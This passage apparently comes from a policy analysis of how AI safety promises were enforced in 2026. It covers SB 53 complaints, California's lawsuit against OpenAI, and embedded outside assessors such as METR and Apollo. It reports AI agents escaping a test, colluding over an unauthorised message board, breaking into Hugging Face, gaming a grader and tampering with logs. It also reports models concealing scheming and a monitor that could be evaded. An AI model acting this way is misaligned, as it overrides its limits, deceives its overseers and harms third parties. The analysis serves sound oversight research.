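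The admissions of 2026 were more serious. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, and that within days Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes. It adds, citing Politico, that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing it, but the company has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it could not have counted on keeping it secret.

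OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is the best recent example of a company apparently giving something up to keep a safety promise. OpenAI had said it would hold back systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and it cancelled the model's planned October release. Its head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

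Outsiders can check whether OpenAI released the model, and it did not. They can't check the standard it promised to apply, because OpenAI has not published the score that would have passed. So they can't tell whether it held the models it did release to the same standard. OpenAI may also not have given up much by withholding the model, because GPT-6.2 Astra was ready in November. And staff could have kept using the model inside the company even though OpenAI decided not to sell it.

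### Complaints under SB 53

A large developer that breaks its own framework may also be violating SB 53. The Midas Project has twice accused OpenAI of violating the law in this way.

The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated its cybersecurity risk High, and its Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the rule, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI interpreted the rule as requiring the safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

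OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Outsiders have little reason to rely on an interpretation that the company first spells out on the day it needs it, even if the rule was ambiguous enough to need interpreting and OpenAI may well have meant it this way all along.

The September complaint is simpler. OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, that it would assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a risk tier from one to three in each category. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers. OpenAI had instead rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the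 Midas Project, does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulations. It might also argue that it assigned the tiers privately, since a promise to assess a model does not always include a promise to publish the result. But SB 53 separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the risks it covers include a model evading its developer's control. On the public evidence, the complaint based on this publication requirement is stronger than the one about the tiers.

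California is not known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 over either of them. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three releases if a court counted each release as one violation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both laws are older than SB 53, which the title page does not cite. The state argues that agents outside their developer's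 control endanger anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet.

Much of the suit alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match its promises. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) also reports the allegation that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. If the allegation is true, OpenAI broke one of the framework's central promises.

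According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI is not known to have promised to publish every incident, so the gap does not by itself show a broken promise. It could still help the state argue that the company's public statements were misleading.

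Investigators had trouble getting more detail. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. In the complaint, the state says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. A nonprofit working from public documents is unlikely to get more than a state with subpoena power did.

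The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri as saying the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the incidents. He objected that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) also quotes his promise to keep working constructively with the Attorney General. Other companies' models have escaped from tests, but that does not answer the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own monitoring.

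The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, pay restitution and surrender profits. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted eighty incidents, the total would be $400,000 for both defendants. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, a million customers would bring the maximum to $5 billion.

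No court has ruled on the allegations. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond formally after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's full answer may not come until mid-December.

### What changes when a promise becomes binding

Before 2026, a company that broke its safety framework mainly risked bad publicity. Under SB 53, it also risks a penalty, and its staff can report the breach with legal protection. Lawyers therefore have good reason to check every sentence of a framework before the company publishes it.

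This gives companies an incentive to promise less. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to write that it will run a particular test for biological weapons before every release. If it makes that promise and later skips the test, it could owe up to $1 million. If it promises only "appropriate testing", it can still run the same test, and skipping it is much less likely to break the law. Outside graders may mark the developer down slightly for the vague wording, but a cautious lawyer will usually accept that.

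Companies can also limit the risk by separating legal duties from voluntary goals, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework and its RSP. OpenAI also has two documents, though the September complaint shows how easily people can disagree about what each one requires. A good argument for this separation is that a company can set itself ambitious goals without being fined for narrowly missing one. The drawback is that its most ambitious promises may be the hardest to enforce.

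California's suit could make this separation less useful to companies. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements in a blog post or a voluntary policy as well as in a document that SB 53 requires. A victory for the state would therefore make it riskier to exaggerate any safety practice, and might also lead some companies to describe fewer of their practices.

Legislators can reduce the incentive to promise less by writing more of the duties into law, because a company cannot escape a legal duty by leaving it out of its framework. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. The proposal would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also calls for stronger protections throughout development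 to stop models getting around their own developer's security controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to ask for changes to SB 53.

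## Reviews by outsiders with inside access

California says OpenAI disclosed little even under subpoena. Yet soon after the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices at the company's invitation, studying what its agents had done. Invited reviewers can see evidence that nobody else outside a company can get. In return, the company has a large say in what they examine and publish.

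### What inside access adds

When a company says it monitors its AI agents closely, most outsiders can only judge whether the claim sounds plausible. An assessor inside the company can look up what the monitors covered, ask the engineers what the monitors miss, and try to evade them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that assessors draw on systems, staff and documents together, so that they can check each against the others.

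In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's monitoring and found that a small change to an agent's settings could make the system misclassify the agent's activity, so that the monitors would probably never look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and had also found new vulnerabilities.

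Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. A model may also start scheming against its developers during training and then learn to keep this out of its visible reasoning, so a tester who sees only the final version could miss it.

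Preparing for an outside review can itself uncover incidents. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed some, and that those contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have found it so soon if it had not been collecting transcripts for METR.

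### The terms that decide what a review is worth

Suppose an assessor discovers that a company's monitors check only 60% of its agents' work, although the company has told the public that they check nearly all of it. What the public learns depends on the contract:

- If the company has a veto, the public may learn nothing.
- If the company can redact anything non-public, the assessor may be able to write that monitoring is weaker than advertised, but not give the figure.
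- If the company can delay publication, the figure comes out after the company has had time to fix the problem. This is sensible when attackers could exploit the flaw, but the models may be running in the meantime.
- If the contract covers only one training run, the assessor might never have looked at the monitors.

Payment and selection can influence a review before it starts. An assessor who wants another invitation has a reason to soften a finding even if nobody asks. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, keep editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on the result. They also want the company to justify any refusal of access.

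Companies have good reasons to control what information gets out. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Amodei has proposed limiting redactions to material that is commercially sensitive, security-sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party. Under his proposal, a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's own principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

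### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" estimate with three main claims: the company's models are unlikely to be very good at doing harmful things undetected, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped its notice, and its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in a narrower way. Anthropic is less confident that the safeguards would work if a model were severely and pervasively misaligned, and calls success in that case only "somewhat likely".

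On 20 October, METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

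METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement, because Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the argument for low risk weakens with each new model, and Anthropic will need better evidence about alignment or safeguards to replace it.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could find weak steps in the argument but could not check its factual claims against Anthropic's records. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and METR's readers still don't know what they were. These examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

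Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Its comments on the draft led METR to clarify some wording and improve part of its methodology, but not to change any conclusion. Anthropic had conceded in its own report that its models might be better at covert action and might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

Reviews can also change the document under review. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. One assessed the text it had received, and the other accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

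METR had much better access for its November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic heavily redacted the report. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers should not assume that all of it points towards danger. The October review, which had little access and was subject to a company veto, was published without redactions. A company that shows an assessor more also has more to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of its candour.

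### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face on their own to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder. METR soon called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least check the company's investigation. OpenAI agreed to let METR and Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved.

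*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what Greenblatt and two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, found. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they worked out a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

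METR also corrected the account of the agents' motive, finding that they seemed to care mainly about learning how the test was scored, and less about stealing answers. If agents only wanted the answers, a company could lock them away, but a drive to find out how a grader works could appear in any task that has one. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers had seen a similar tendency in o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025.

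The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The three of them also had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but allowed more visits after the investigators asked how it had assembled the data and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

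OpenAI could have redacted almost anything that wasn't public. According to the opening of METR's report, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report indicated it. The scope limited the review more than the redactions did. OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on that week, so their review can't test California's later allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times.

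The investigation left two other questions open. The investigators could not experiment on the model, so they could describe the goals the agents seemed to pursue but not establish how training had produced them. They studied the agents, not OpenAI's managers, so their report can't settle whether executives ignored staff who had warned them about weak monitoring months earlier.

As a form of incident disclosure, this was still clearly better than a company's own account. Within about six weeks of the break-in, the public had the number of agents involved, a better explanation of why they acted as they did, and a list of the investigation's limits. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to allow any of this that quickly.

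### Anthropic's and OpenAI's arrangements compared

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun working inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given the six employees office space and equipment. A month later, OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the agreements' terms.

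| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Its own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
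| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its own findings; OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report on released models only, with redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

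METR has the most freedom at Anthropic. Amodei promised assessors ongoing access and permissions like those of the company's own risk assessors, so METR can pursue new questions as they arise. At OpenAI, each assessor starts from an agreed subject. METR can set its own priorities within that arrangement, but for now only for a single training run. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

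OpenAI's arrangements are also shorter. Apollo's team of six has four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes to return for a fuller assessment in early 2027. A company's systems can change a lot between visits, so Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence and public reports at least every quarter.

Access to staff is the most disputed difference. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on its approved list, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving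 assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should make it easier to withstand losing one company's goodwill. Goodfire seems less independent, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work. That work may well make models safer, but it gives the public weaker evidence than an assessment written for outsiders.

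Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and can complain to the committee about its access. Some directors will therefore see results about internal models that the public won't. Other companies should copy this arrangement. By contrast, METR's report on its March pilot at Anthropic described no formal process for escalating a problem the company declined to fix.

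Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right. OpenAI could still keep the promise by widening access in 2027.

Google DeepMind and Meta have given outside reviewers some inside access by taking part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI internally. Each then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR removed some context without marking every omission. The embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues described in September had all taken place at Anthropic or OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also reported that Elon Musk of xAI had expressed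 general support for the idea, though this does not commit xAI to any specific action.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, keeps staff permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. Like these examiners and inspectors, METR's staff can watch decisions develop instead of reading about them afterwards.

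The comparison with bank examiners fails because METR lacks their power. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, and the examiner's agency can order the bank to change its practices. Anthropic chose METR, can end the arrangement and doesn't have to follow its advice. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR employees from auditing Anthropic.

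Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms. The lack of a veto addresses part of the complaint, but not the part about authority. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them know each other. Bank regulation offers a more practical remedy, a law that bars some senior examiners for a year from taking paid work with a bank they have supervised. Anthropic has also somewhat reduced its managers' control over the choice of reviewers. According to Signal and Syntax, version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that can elect most of the board, approve outside reviewers of risk reports.

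A company that ended METR's access would have to explain itself to customers, staff and legislators, which gives METR some leverage. But a company would be most willing to end that access anyway when it was about to do something it expected METR to condemn. The compulsory audits in Illinois remove this choice, though only from 2028 and for a narrower purpose.

METR is unusually well informed, but it lacks a regulator's legal power. The public can read its reports, though, whereas a bank examiner's reports on individual banks are confidential. Legal power also doesn't guarantee good supervision. Federal Reserve supervisors recorded serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank but did not get the bank to fix them before it collapsed in 2023.

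### Whether staff can confide in an assessor

An engineer worried about a release might find an embedded assessor easier to approach than a state official, because the assessor works in the same building and will understand a technical argument. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site reviewers things they haven't told their managers, but warn that others may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

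Apollo's terms at OpenAI make it risky for employees to speak to Apollo confidentially. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her. OpenAI would therefore learn of her attempt, even if Apollo wanted to protect her.

An employee on the list can talk more freely, but Apollo can't publish what she says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because she may be mistaken. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. She can probably help most by telling Apollo where to look, for example at a log or test result it can check itself.

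METR's position at Anthropic looks more promising. Charnock and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee whom METR had already interviewed for its *Frontier Risk Report*. But having access like an employee's doesn't let METR protect the people who talk to it, and American whistleblower laws generally don't cover such conversations. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job at OpenAI over his contact with METR.

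A company could make its assessors much safer to talk to without any new law. It would have to promise in writing that any employee may discuss safety with them without telling a manager, that it won't treat these conversations as misconduct, and that the assessors may withhold names and take serious concerns to the board. The risk to trade secrets would be modest, since the assessors already handle secrets under contract. Without such a promise, an employee with a serious concern should talk to her own lawyer before talking to an assessor.
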